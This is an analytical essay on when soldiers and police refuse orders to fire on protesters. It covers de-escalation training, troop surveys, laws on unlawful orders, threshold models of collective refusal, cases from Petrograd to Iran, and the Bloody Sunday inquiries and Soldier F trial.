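The evidence for de-escalation training is better. The course with the strongest results is ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics). The Police Executive Research Forum, an American police organisation, designed it mainly for encounters with people in crisis who do not have guns. Officers practise keeping their distance, using cover, talking, and asking themselves what the threat is before they act. This is close to what the lieutenant should do about the man in the square.

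Robin Engel and colleagues evaluated the course in Louisville, Kentucky, where the police department began training its patrol divisions in 2019. The divisions took the course in stages and in random order, so for several months the researchers could compare trained officers with untrained ones. They reported in 2022 that after the training, police used force in about 28% fewer incidents, with 26% fewer injuries to civilians and 36% fewer to officers. The drop in officer injuries is relevant to police who fear that hesitating will get them hurt.

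These are large effects for a short course, and the design is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison. But they come from one department, and most of the force involved fists, holds or stun guns. The study can't show that the training prevents shootings, which are too rare to measure in one city over a year. It also didn't examine crowds. On 1 June 2020 Louisville police and National Guard soldiers went to disperse people who were out after a curfew. A police officer fired pepper balls towards the door of David McAtee's restaurant, McAtee fired a pistol, and a guardsman shot him dead. His death suggests that skills for talking to one distressed person may not carry over to dispersing crowds at night, though a single case doesn't refute the trial.

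### Training officers in restraint

Armies have mostly relied on teaching the law and ethics of war. In a 2022 article, the political scientist Andrew Bell compared cadets at West Point, the American army's academy, with cadets who train part-time at ordinary universities. He reported signs that more intensive instruction strengthens officers' support for restraint towards civilians. However, his surveys measured beliefs rather than behaviour, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students before their training starts.

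The beliefs may also give way when two lessons conflict. American instructors teach foreign soldiers both to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders. In *Mixed Messages*, Joyce (2021) used a survey experiment to test what happens when an elected government orders something that violates human rights. The subjects were soldiers in the Armed Forces of Liberia, which the United States had helped to build from scratch. When the two norms clashed, soldiers' support for human rights weakened, especially among those with more American training. Joyce thinks that soldiers then fall back on loyalty to their own institution. She calls the results preliminary, and they concern one small army. Still, they are a good reason for instructors to teach which rule comes first, using an order to fire on a crowd as the example.

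### What American troops say they would do

In June 2025, shortly after President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops. Carpenter and Santoso (2025), in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, report that only 9% said they would obey any order, and another 9% did not know. When asked to describe an obviously unlawful order in their own words, 26% mentioned harming civilians.

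When the questions became specific, only between a third and a half of respondents said they would disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Many people therefore accept a duty to disobey but don't say they would disobey an order to shoot civilians.

Small changes to the survey affected the answers. Reminding people that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. Of those who got the question about the nuclear bomb first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. This is encouraging for anyone who trains soldiers, because a few minutes' thought made a difference, but it also means that many of the answers weren't firm convictions.

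Survey answers are weak evidence of conduct for other reasons too. People risk nothing by saying they would refuse. They know from the survey that the targets are civilians, while soldiers given a real order may hear them called rioters or terrorists and be told only to use necessary force. The people who answer may also be unusual. Just Security's *What do future U.S. generals think about dissent, disobedience and resignation?* describes an earlier survey of senior American officers in which fewer than one in five of the students at the three war colleges took part. And Milgram's students were off by a factor of about fifty when they predicted what other people would do. Surveys could also underestimate refusal, because some soldiers who tell a researcher they would shoot may find that they can't when they see who is in front of them.

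UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes Charli Carpenter, who directs the survey, as saying that whether troops would really disobey is "a murkier question".

### Getting advice before the order

A soldier who doubts an order may have nobody to ask except the officers who gave it or passed it on. The Orders Project, which American military lawyers founded in 2020, puts these soldiers in touch with experienced lawyers outside the chain of command. It gives no legal advice itself and says it doesn't encourage disobedience. Demand for such help seems to have grown. Carpenter and Santoso mention a recent spike in calls to the GI Rights Hotline, a separate service.

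The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) lists questions for lawyers to work through. Some are basic, such as whether there was an order or only a suggestion, and whether it required immediate action. Others concern whether the soldier sought clarification from a higher authority and whether he should have tried another remedy first.

A soldier may be able to interpret a doubtful order in a way that makes it lawful. In the sourcebook's example, an officer told to shoot protesters in the legs could instead tell his subordinates to "demonstrate firmness within the limits of the law". This qualified compliance might well save lives, but it could also leave the superior believing that his order stands, and he may repeat it to someone who takes it literally.

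Legal advice is most useful in the days before a deployment, when a lieutenant can ask what he should do if he is ordered to clear a square, and write down the answer.

### Laws that protect people who refuse

American law protects soldiers who report wrongdoing better than it protects those who refuse to take part in it. A federal statute forbids reprisals against service members for communicating with Congress or an inspector general, but a soldier who refuses an order has no similar protection.

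Soldiers who refuse orders together face an especially high legal risk. According to The Orders Project, a soldier commits mutiny if he refuses orders "in concert with any other person" and intends to override lawful military authority. The maximum penalty is death. Soldiers who jointly refuse to shoot unarmed people have a good defense, because nobody has lawful authority to order it. But the threat of the charge presumably discourages them from discussing a refusal beforehand, and Milgram's results suggest that people find it much easier to refuse alongside others.

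German law protects soldiers who refuse orders more than American law does. Under the Soldiers Act of 1956, a soldier may refuse an order that violates human dignity and must refuse one that would be a crime to carry out. Under Germany's military penal code, a soldier who refuses because he wrongly believes an order is criminal isn't punished if he can't be blamed for the mistake. In 2005 a German court went further and cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on military software because he feared it would help the American war in Iraq. An American officer who refused for the same reason would almost certainly have lost his case.

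The rule on honest mistakes probably matters most when soldiers face a crowd. Without it, a lieutenant who is 90% sure that an order to fire is unlawful may still be safer obeying it, because the law would excuse a reasonable mistake if he shoots but not if he refuses.

South Korean law protected soldiers less explicitly when Colonel Cho and others held back in December 2024. Its military criminal law punished only disobedience of legitimate orders, and its Supreme Court had held in the 1980s that nobody has a duty to follow a plainly unlawful one. But the statute on military service required soldiers to obey their superiors and had no provision for unlawful orders. After the failed attempt at martial law, members of parliament proposed amendments that would expressly let soldiers refuse such orders. A colonel could cite a clause like that to his commander. It would also need something like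 the German rule on honest mistakes to protect him if he wrongly judged an order to be unlawful.

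## What follows when units refuse

The danger of refusing to fire depends on how many others refuse. A captain can have one lieutenant arrested and replaced, but if every platoon in the city refuses, nobody is left to make the arrests. A soldier rarely knows how many others will refuse when he has to decide.

In 1917 mutinies spread through nearly half the divisions of the French army on the Western Front. Courts convicted some 3,400 soldiers and passed more than 500 death sentences, but the army executed at most about fifty men. Its new commander, Philippe Pétain, also improved leave and food and stopped the high-casualty attacks. He needed the rest of the mutineers to hold the line, so he could not punish them as he might have punished one man. Social scientists call this a coordination problem, because each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

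### Ten soldiers

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how such decisions combine to produce group behavior. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any either-or choice whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others make it, such as joining a strike.

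Suppose ten soldiers receive an order to fire. The first will refuse even if nobody else does, so his threshold is 0. The second will refuse once one other soldier has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who will refuse only if all nine others have. The first soldier lowers his rifle, so the second refuses, then the third, and so on until all ten have refused.

Now suppose the second soldier's threshold is 2 instead of 1. The first soldier still refuses, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins him and the other nine fire.

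| Soldiers who have refused so far | Willing to refuse in the first platoon | Willing to refuse in the second platoon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

Granovetter wrote this as *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the number of soldiers who have refused by round *t* and *F*(*r*) is the number whose threshold is *r* or lower. Refusal stops spreading when *F*(*r*) equals *r*, which happens at ten refusals in the first platoon and one in the second.

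The average threshold is 4.5 in the first platoon and 4.6 in the second, so a survey of their opinions would show almost no difference between them. This is why Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. Some soldiers who take part in a massacre may have been waiting for one more man to lower his rifle, though people tend to assume afterward that they were willing killers.

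Accidents can affect whether a unit refuses as much as soldiers' convictions can. If the fourth soldier in the second platoon has a jammed rifle and the others think he is refusing, they see two refusals instead of one. The second and third soldiers then refuse too, and the rest follow.

The model takes thresholds as given and doesn't explain why one soldier is braver than another. In this simple form, everyone can see everyone else, but a soldier in a street may see only the men on either side of him. The model also counts all refusals equally, though a sergeant's would probably influence more people than a recruit's. It applies to shooting as well as refusing, because soldiers may also be waiting for somebody else to shoot first.

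### How rulers keep refusal from spreading

Punishment makes it riskier to refuse first, and a government needs to frighten or remove only the few soldiers with the lowest thresholds for refusing. If, among the ten soldiers, the one who would have refused first is in a cell or deserted the night before, the other nine all fire.

Surveillance makes it dangerous for soldiers to find out what their comrades think. Political officers and informers don't have to catch many people to have this effect, since a soldier who suspects one of his nine comrades is an informer will probably keep his doubts from all of them. Separating units and cutting communications also helps stop refusal from spreading, because soldiers don't hear that others have refused.

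A ruler can also choose troops who are unlikely to sympathise with the crowd. China's leaders brought in units from outside Beijing in 1989. Bahrain's monarchy relies on a largely Sunni army, including recruits from abroad, in a country where most citizens are Shia. When protests grew in 2011, Saudi troops and Emirati police arrived to guard important sites while Bahrain's own forces cleared the streets.

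In what political scientists call ethnic stacking, a ruler fills the army with members of his own ethnic or religious group, who may fear what a new government would do to them. Counterbalancing means building up a second force, such as a militia or a presidential guard, that can replace the army or fight it. But if the ruler underfunds the army to pay for this second force, the army may be glad to see him go. This is one explanation for why Tunisia's army abandoned President Ben Ali in 2011.

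### Which armies refuse

*Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) sorts armies by how the ruler has tried to prevent a coup. Grewal expects armies filled with the ruler's own ethnic group to shoot protesters, and armies that are neglected and held in check by rival security forces to refuse. Armies whose generals have been bought off and that hold a share of political power could do either. Egypt's army, for example, held back in 2011 but killed hundreds of protesters in 2013.

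Other scholars give longer lists of causes. Zoltan Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) compares cases from Iran in 1979 to the Arab uprisings of 2011. He considers divisions inside the army, whether it has conscripts, how the government has treated it, and whether the generals think the government deserves to survive, along with the protests and foreign pressure. The list is useful to someone who knows a particular army well, but so many factors make it easy to explain almost any outcome afterwards. In a 2013 article on Egypt, Bahrain and Syria, Sharon Nepstad stresses what soldiers gain from the government and whether they think it is about to fall.

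Grewal surveyed soldiers while protests were still going on. In 2019 Algerians began marching every Friday against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who was seeking a fifth term although a stroke had left him almost fully paralysed. Grewal bought advertisements on Facebook, and 2,235 people who passed his checks said they were serving or had served in the military. He asked whether "the military" would obey an order to repress the protesters. Of those who answered, 73.5% expected it to refuse and 10.5% expected it to obey. He asked about the military as a whole partly because soldiers decide whether to obey by guessing what other soldiers will do.

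Early results published in Brookings' *Algeria’s uprising* found that soldiers and junior officers largely shared the protesters' aims, while senior officers were more resistant. Grewal then tested what might change people's expectations by giving randomly chosen groups different reminders:

- The chant "the army and the people are brothers" made conscripts about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, but volunteers about 8 points less likely.
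- The opposition's call for democratic control of the armed forces made officers expect more repression, with no such effect on ordinary soldiers.
- Russia's support for the government lowered expectations of restraint by about 7 points. Russia is Algeria's main arms supplier. A reminder that the United Nations backed the protests did nothing.

People who saw the protests as completely peaceful were also about 10 points more likely to expect restraint, and among senior officers the gap was about 35 points. This comparison wasn't experimental, so officers who already disliked the idea of shooting may have been more willing to call the protests peaceful. The sample also included only 70 senior officers.

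The survey has other weaknesses. Only about a third of the respondents were still serving, and nobody without internet access could take part. Most importantly, Algeria's government never ordered its soldiers to fire on these protests, so it is unknown whether the respondents would have acted as they said they would.

### Does defection make protests succeed?

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 study by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Most aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. The study counted defection only when large parts of the security forces stopped carrying out orders.

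Their most striking result is that defection multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, by 46 after allowing for other factors. The chance of success can't have been 46 times as high, because nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large-scale defection. A ratio that large probably means that very few of the failed campaigns had any, so the estimate depends on a handful of cases. Grewal cites a more modest figure from their 2011 book, in which defections made mass uprisings 60% more likely to succeed.

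For violent campaigns, defection had no statistically significant effect. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, defection also did not differ significantly between nonviolent protest and armed rebellion. This result fits poorly with Grewal's survey, though the survey measured soldiers' expectations and the paper measured the breakdown of whole forces.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Soldiers may defect because they see that the government is losing, in which case defection is partly a result of the campaign's success. Stephan and Chenoweth didn't record whether defections came before or after the turning point, and they say their design can't establish cause. They also acknowledge that their data omit campaigns crushed at the start.

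People can also protest because they already expect the army to hold back. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, reminded some Algerians that their army consisted largely of conscripts. Those people expected less repression and were more willing to protest. If that expectation makes crowds larger, large crowds and disobedient armies will often appear together even if neither does much to cause the other.

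Defection almost certainly matters, because a ruler can't clear a street without people willing to do it. But nobody has a good estimate of how much, and a soldier can't use these figures to work out what his own refusal would achieve.

### Petrograd, 1917

In February 1917, strikes and food protests filled Petrograd, then the Russian capital. On 25 February (Julian calendar), Tsar Nicholas II telegraphed the local commander an order to end the disorder the next day. Soldiers shot dozens of people on 26 February. One company of the Pavlovsky Regiment mutinied that day, but no other unit joined it, and the authorities arrested nineteen men as ringleaders.

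A training detachment of the Volynsky Regiment had been among the troops that fired. Overnight its sergeants, led by Timofei Kirpichnikov, agreed not to go out again. In the morning the soldiers defied their captain, and somebody shot him dead as he left. The men could now expect execution unless other soldiers joined them, so they hurried to the neighbouring barracks to get more men to join. Estimates in Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's history of the revolution put the number of mutineers at about 10,000 that morning, 67,000 by the evening and 170,000 by 1 March.

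Nicholas sent General Nikolai Ivanov from the front with reliable troops, but the high command soon called off the expedition, and the tsar abdicated on 2 March. The garrison was unusually easy to turn against the tsar because many of its men were recent recruits who did not want to go to the front, and they lived in crowded barracks within walking distance of each other.

Despite the mass refusal, fighting in the city killed or wounded roughly 1,400 people. Crowds and mutineers killed policemen and officers, some of whom had already surrendered.

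### Syria from 2011

When President Bashar al-Assad's forces began shooting protesters in the spring of 2011, many Syrian soldiers who objected deserted alone or in small groups. Most of the deserters were Sunni, while Assad belonged to the Alawite minority, which dominated the officer corps and the best-equipped units. Grewal notes that protesters' friendly appeals won over some conscripts but not the core of the army.

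Desertion kept these men from having to kill protesters. Their units also lost the soldiers most likely to refuse and were left with those who were more willing to obey or more afraid to disobey.

In July 2011 a group of officers who had fled announced that they had formed the Free Syrian Army. At first its members said they were protecting demonstrators, an understandable aim after months of killing. But armed resistance also helped the government persuade its remaining soldiers that they were fighting for their lives. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that the war had killed about 307,000 civilians in its first ten years.

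Nepstad uses Syria to argue that a divided army can turn an uprising into a civil war. That is a serious reason for soldiers to worry about partial defection. But the government was already shooting unarmed people, and a soldier who refused to join in did not start a war. The war grew out of that shooting, the decision to fight back, and the weapons that foreign governments later sent to both sides.

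The Syrian army held together for over thirteen years, then collapsed in less than two weeks when rebels advanced on Damascus in late 2024. Poor pay and the weakness of Assad's foreign allies had already done much to weaken it. But few soldiers wanted to be the last ones fighting once they saw other units taking off their uniforms.

### Madagascar, October 2025

Protests over water and electricity cuts began in Madagascar in late September 2025. The United Nations said at least 22 people died in the first days, a figure the government disputed. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and administration, released a video urging soldiers, gendarmes and police to refuse orders to shoot. They then went into the centre of the capital with the protesters.

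A public appeal from a whole unit solves much of the coordination problem. Every soldier in the country could learn that a large group had already refused, and could expect that his comrades knew it too. Gendarmes exchanged fire with CAPSAT, and one CAPSAT soldier died, but no large force tried to retake the capital.

By the day after its refusal, CAPSAT had claimed command of the armed forces and installed its own choice as their chief. President Andry Rajoelina fled. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT announced that the military was taking power. He said he was suspending several institutions, including the constitutional court, although that court invited him to act as head of state. He was sworn in as president three days later and promised elections within two years. By then the African Union had suspended the country.

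The same unit had mutinied in 2009 after security forces killed protesters. That mutiny helped bring Rajoelina himself to power, and the country did not hold another presidential election until 2013.

### Iran, January 2026

Protests that began in Iran in December 2025 spread to all 31 provinces. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) cites eyewitness reports that security forces received orders on the evening of 8 January to shoot to kill. The group says the Revolutionary Guards and their Basij militia did most of the killing over the next two days.

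The death toll is disputed. The government's figure is 3,117. Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران* reports that the organisation Iran Human Rights has identified more than 4,200 of the dead and describes this as a minimum. Hindustan Times' *The 48 Hours When Iran’s Future Hung in the Balance* reports that rights groups have documented at least 7,000 deaths. At the end of January, the Center for Human Rights in Iran listed 6,479 confirmed deaths and another 17,091 under review, which shouldn't be added to the toll until they are confirmed.

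The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026) reports that the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran gave no total of its own in September 2026, but had "strong grounds to believe" that the true number was significantly higher than the government's. The mission found that security forces had shot people who posed no imminent threat, including some who were running away. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) adds that the mission concluded the authorities had committed crimes against humanity, including murder.

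Press reports of dissent in the security forces are mostly anonymous and unverified. Ynet quotes a member of the Revolutionary Guards, speaking through an intermediary, who said he had known about the orders to shoot but was still shocked by the brutality, and had stopped reporting for work. A police officer in Tehran said that many of his colleagues were close to psychological collapse. The Guards' public threats against disobedience suggest that their leaders feared it, but don't prove that it was widespread. Even if both men were telling the truth, their accounts don't show that any unit refused to fire.

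The speed of the crackdown may have helped the Iranian government. Iran Human Rights could date most of the deaths it verified, and 91% of the dated deaths occurred on 8 and 9 January. In Madagascar, soldiers had more than two weeks to watch the protests and talk to one another before CAPSAT acted. The Guardsman in Ynet's report walked out after the worst of the killing, too late for his refusal to persuade anyone to hold fire that night.

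The authorities also cut off nearly all digital communication on 8 January. Iran Human Rights collected testimony that many people who went out the next day didn't know how many had died the night before. Policemen and soldiers probably knew little about what other units were doing either, apart from what their commanders told them.

The Hindustan Times article reports that some protesters attacked police stations, banks and government offices. Grewal's findings suggest that this would have made it easier for commanders to justify shooting. But Bahrain's army had put down protests that Grewal describes as strongly committed to nonviolence, so calmer crowds might not have saved the Iranians. The Guards and the Basij exist largely to protect the Islamic Republic, and many of their members would have had a lot to lose if it fell.

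### Declining to shoot and taking power

People who think soldiers should obey because the alternative is military rule can point to Madagascar. A unit that finds the government can't make it fire also learns that the government can't stop it from taking power. Protesters may encourage the soldiers to go further, and the officers may come to enjoy their popularity.

Algeria shows that an army can gain power without staging a coup or firing on protesters. President Bouteflika resigned on 2 April 2019, within hours of the army chief of staff's final demand for his removal. The army did not join the protesters. It pressed ahead with its own plan for elections while the police arrested hundreds of people. In *Why Algeria's army abandoned Bouteflika*, Grewal (2019) warned that the army's part in the president's fall could make it harder to build a democracy.

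Refusal often leads to a better outcome. In Tunisia the army let civilians run the transition after Ben Ali fled in 2011. In South Korea the soldiers who moved slowly in December 2024 left parliament and the courts to deal with the president. Obedience can also strengthen the generals, since a ruler who survives only because the army shot his opponents will find it hard to refuse its demands. In Egypt the worst massacre came in 2013, when the security forces were obeying leaders the army had put in power.

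The risk of military rule is therefore a reason to limit what soldiers do after refusing, but not a good reason to shoot people. A soldier who declines to fire keeps his weapon out of a political dispute, but if he then arrests ministers, occupies the television station or chooses the next president, he is using it to settle the dispute. A useful test is whether he would accept the government staying in office if it withdrew the order. CAPSAT's first appeal might have passed this test, but by the time it was naming a new head of the armed forces, it was plainly doing more than refusing to fire.

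Soldiers may have to go beyond refusing and point their weapons at another unit to stop it from killing people, as Hugh Thompson's crew did at My Lai. That can be justified for as long as the killing would otherwise continue, but it gives them no right to govern once the danger has passed. If a general's refusal brings down the government, he should likewise leave the choice of its replacement to parliament, the courts or an election.

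The lieutenant has far less power than that, but his refusal can still influence soldiers outside his platoon of thirty. He can report over the open radio that his platoon will not shoot people who are attacking nobody. Officers in other platoons will hear that one platoon has already refused, and can decide for themselves whether to do the same. The lieutenant should then keep doing the rest of his job, which may include protecting the nearest police station from the same crowd.

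## How shootings and refusals are judged afterwards

If soldiers fire on people in a square, someone will eventually have to investigate, perhaps within days, perhaps after fifty years. If their lieutenant holds fire and a gunman then kills two protesters, someone will have to judge him too. In both cases, the investigator has to establish what a few frightened people knew during a few minutes.

### Reconstructing the decision

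It helps to take the questions in roughly the order of events, because each answer affects the next. For example, investigators need to know whether an instruction reached a soldier before they can decide whether he disobeyed it, and where he stood before they can establish what he saw.

| Question | Evidence most likely to settle it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What did superiors order? | Written orders, radio recordings and logs | Leaders often give the most important instructions aloud |
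| Who heard the order? | Radio logs and separate interviews at each level | An officer may leave something out when he passes it on |
| What could each person see? | Photographs, video and a visit to the spot | The camera may have had a better view than the soldier |
| What warning did the crowd get? | Recordings and witnesses from both sides | People at the back may have heard nothing |
| Who fired, and in what order? | Video with sound, ammunition counts, bullets matched to rifles | Echoes can make one rifle sound like several |
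| Where did the bullets hit? | Post-mortem examinations, clothing and medical records | A wound in the back doesn't show what the person did a moment earlier |
| What else could the soldiers have done? | Equipment lists, plans and the conduct of neighbouring units | An option may be obvious on a map but not in the street |
| Who stopped the firing? | Radio logs and soldiers' accounts | Firing may stop only because ammunition runs low, as the Hunter Committee found at Amritsar |

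OHCHR's *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025) combines several of these kinds of evidence, for example in its account of a shooting outside Jamuna Future Park, a shopping centre in Dhaka, on 5 August 2024. Witnesses said that soldiers first fired upwards at a peaceful crowd, and that one soldier then shot a man in the head. United Nations investigators checked the time and place of several videos, identified the rifle, and estimated the range at under 50 metres. Neither the videos nor the witness accounts showed any sign of a threat to the soldiers.

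OHCHR neither confirmed nor ruled out witnesses' claims that men in helicopters had fired rifles or shotguns at crowds. The Rapid Action Battalion, a paramilitary force, said it had fired only tear gas and grenades meant to stun or frighten people. Videos showed tear-gas launchers, which can look like rifles from a distance. But the government had shut down the internet on the days of the alleged shootings, which could explain why no clearer footage circulated.

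### What the person believed at the time

As in the McCann case, courts generally judge a shooting by what the shooter believed, but they differ on how good the reasons for that belief must be. In English and Northern Irish criminal law, an honest belief in a threat is enough, and its unreasonableness matters only as evidence that the shooter may not have held it. The jury then asks whether the force was reasonable given the facts as the shooter believed them. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the United States Supreme Court asked what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight".

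Hindsight is hard to put aside. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. People who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. An investigator who knows a dead man was holding a phone will therefore tend to think the soldier should have seen a phone. Hindsight can also favour the soldier, because a reckless guess may look like good judgement if the man turns out to have had a pistol.

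Official accounts usually make a shooting look more careful than it was, because soldiers compare stories and their superiors have careers and policies to defend. OHCHR reported that security and intelligence agencies in Bangladesh confiscated medical records and camera footage from hospitals, and that managers at one hospital pressed staff to record gunshot deaths as accidents.

A court trying to avoid hindsight can end up considering too little of what happened. American lower courts had judged one police shooting by only the two seconds before the officer fired, when he was clinging to a moving car. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously told them to consider everything that led up to the shooting, including the officer's jump onto the car.

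Officers' conduct after a shooting should also be judged separately from the decision to shoot. In July 2024 police near Dhaka shot Shykh Aashhabul Yamin, an unarmed young man who had climbed onto their armoured vehicle. OHCHR accepted that in the heat of the moment the officers may have thought he was a lethal threat. But even a belief that he had a bomb could not excuse them for then throwing him off the vehicle, dragging him across the road and firing tear gas at him while he was dying.

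### Bloody Sunday and the Widgery report

On 30 January 1972, British paratroopers shot dead thirteen people in Londonderry (Derry), Northern Ireland. Thousands had joined a banned march against the imprisonment of suspects without trial. Some young men threw stones at army barriers, and the soldiers went in to arrest them.

The government asked Lord Widgery, the most senior judge in England, to investigate. He heard 114 witnesses and reported within eleven weeks. In *Report of the Tribunal appointed to inquire into the events on Sunday*, Widgery (1972) mostly believed the soldiers, who said they had fired at gunmen and bombers. He wrote that those used to hearing witnesses "could not fail to be impressed by the demeanour of the soldiers".

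That was weak evidence even then, and Widgery should have known it from one of his own findings. Soldier H claimed to have fired 19 shots at a gunman in one window, but photographs and other evidence showed that no bullet had gone through it, so all 19 were unexplained. As for the civilians, Widgery gave considerable weight to lead particles on the hands and clothes of some of the dead. He did not find it proved that any of them had been handling a weapon when he was shot, but he reported a "strong suspicion" that some had done so that afternoon.

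Widgery's summary was also more favourable to the army than the body of his report. In the body he thought shots in a courtyard called Glenfada Park North had probably been fired without justification. In the summary he said only that the firing there "bordered on the reckless", and in his first conclusion he blamed the organisers of the march. The Irish Government's *Bloody Sunday and the Report of the Widgery Tribunal* makes this criticism at length, arguing that his findings could have supported very different conclusions.

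### What Saville found

A second inquiry, under Lord Saville, began in 1998 and reported in 2010. Saville, Hoyt and Toohey (2010), in *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry*, found that none of the people the soldiers killed or wounded was posing a threat of death or serious injury.

At 4.07 p.m. Brigadier Patrick MacLellan authorised one company to go through a barrier and arrest rioters. He told it not to fight a running battle down Rossville Street, because he wanted to keep the soldiers away from the peaceful marchers. Lieutenant Colonel Derek Wilford sent in a second company without permission, in vehicles, and did not pass on the restriction. Widgery had found that Wilford did not exceed his orders.

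An officer known as Lieutenant N then fired the first rifle shots in the area after the soldiers arrived, aiming over people's heads. Tall buildings and the old city walls made it hard to tell where a shot came from, and some soldiers seem to have thought that IRA gunmen were attacking. Within about ten minutes they had fired more than 100 rounds. No soldier gave a warning before shooting any of the casualties, although each carried a card that required one in most circumstances. Their company commander gave no order to control the firing until all the casualties had fallen.

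Saville and colleagues did not assume that a soldier who lied afterwards had known at the time that he was doing wrong. He might have believed in the threat and embroidered his story later. They therefore asked about each man separately, and their answers varied a good deal:

- Two soldiers who wounded a boy of 15 probably thought that he was, or might be, about to throw a nail bomb.
- The soldier who probably shot Jackie Duddy, aged 17, may have suspected a bomb but could not have been confident enough to justify firing.
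- Lance Corporal F, who shot Michael Kelly, also 17, either believed that nobody there posed a threat or did not care.

They were just as careful about hindsight when they judged Wilford. They blamed him for sending soldiers into a crowded area where he himself expected that they might have to fight the IRA, because he should have considered who might die in that fight. The fight never happened, and they did not blame him for failing to predict that his soldiers would shoot unarmed people without justification.

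Prime Minister David Cameron apologised and called the killings "both unjustified and unjustifiable", as JURIST's *UK ‘Bloody Sunday’ inquiry concludes casualties were unjustified* (2010) reports. For the families, this also cleared the names of people officials had labelled gunmen and bombers.

### The acquittal of Soldier F

Saville made no recommendation about prosecutions, according to BBC's *Key findings*. Prosecutors eventually charged only one soldier with murder. Soldier F, the lance corporal in Saville's report, stood trial in Belfast for two murders and five attempted murders in Glenfada Park North. On 23 October 2025 Judge Patrick Lynch, sitting without a jury, acquitted him.

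According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Court Finds Solder F Not Guilty* (2025), the judge thought the shootings were unlawful. He was sure that the soldiers had neither needed to defend themselves nor believed they did. He found that Soldiers E, F, G and H were in the group responsible, and that its members had "totally lost all sense of military discipline". But a criminal court can't convict a man just for belonging to a group, so the prosecution had to prove that F himself fired with intent to kill or intentionally helped others who did.

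Nobody could show whose bullets had hit whom, and no civilian witness directly implicated F. Before the verdict, Lynch (2025) noted in *The King v Soldier "F"* that the prosecution accepted its case depended entirely on hearsay, namely old statements attributed to F's fellow soldiers. The important ones came from G and H. Forces News reports that G had died and H declined to appear for fear of incriminating himself, so F's lawyers could not question either.

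The judge had other reasons for distrusting the statements:

- Military police had apparently compared the soldiers' accounts in 1972 and let them change details that did not match, so the two statements did not independently support each other.
- Both men had lied under oath to official inquiries.
- Both had claimed self-defence, and that claim would have looked weaker if F had stood beside them and seen no need to fire.

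F's own statements might have helped the prosecution, but the court could not use them against him. The military police had compelled soldiers to answer in 1972 without the usual legal safeguards, and the Attorney General had promised witnesses at the Saville Inquiry that prosecutors would not use their evidence against them. Such a promise helps an inquiry establish what happened by encouraging soldiers to talk, but it also removes some of the best evidence from any later trial.

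The two results are therefore compatible. Saville and colleagues could say that F or H had more likely than not killed William McKinney. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and "F or H" falls far short of that standard. The acquittal was probably correct on the evidence before the judge. Much of the fault lies with those who investigated in 1972, when detectives could have questioned every soldier separately and under caution. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reports that many relatives now think a successful prosecution of any soldier is unlikely.

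### When leaders answer for killings

A leader who orders an unlawful killing is responsible for it under the ordinary rules of criminal liability. Command responsibility covers leaders who let their subordinates kill unlawfully. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that a military commander had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The test of knowledge is harder to meet for civilian leaders, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

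Whether a commander is blamed for failing to stop a shooting depends heavily on how long it lasted. On Bloody Sunday the shooting was over in minutes, and the company commander, Major Edward Loden, could not see what his men were firing at. The Saville Inquiry accepted that while people were being hit he neither realised nor should have realised that the shooting was unjustified. The killings in Bangladesh went on for three weeks, which left far more time to recognise what was happening.

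Control over the forces is fairly easy to establish in Bangladesh. The heads of the border guards and, in effect, the Rapid Action Battalion reported directly to the home affairs minister. He and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina also received regular reports from several sources. Senior officials told OHCHR that reports to Hasina on 21 July and in early August specifically raised concern about excessive force. Nevertheless, before it fell, the government does not appear to have made any genuine effort to investigate its forces.

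ThePrint highlights the OHCHR report's most damaging allegation, that Hasina asked officials to kill protesters and hide their bodies. OHCHR based its findings about the leadership on testimony from senior officials and other inside sources. Some of those officials were in prison and had reason to blame her, but records of her phone calls supported their account that she had supervised operations closely.

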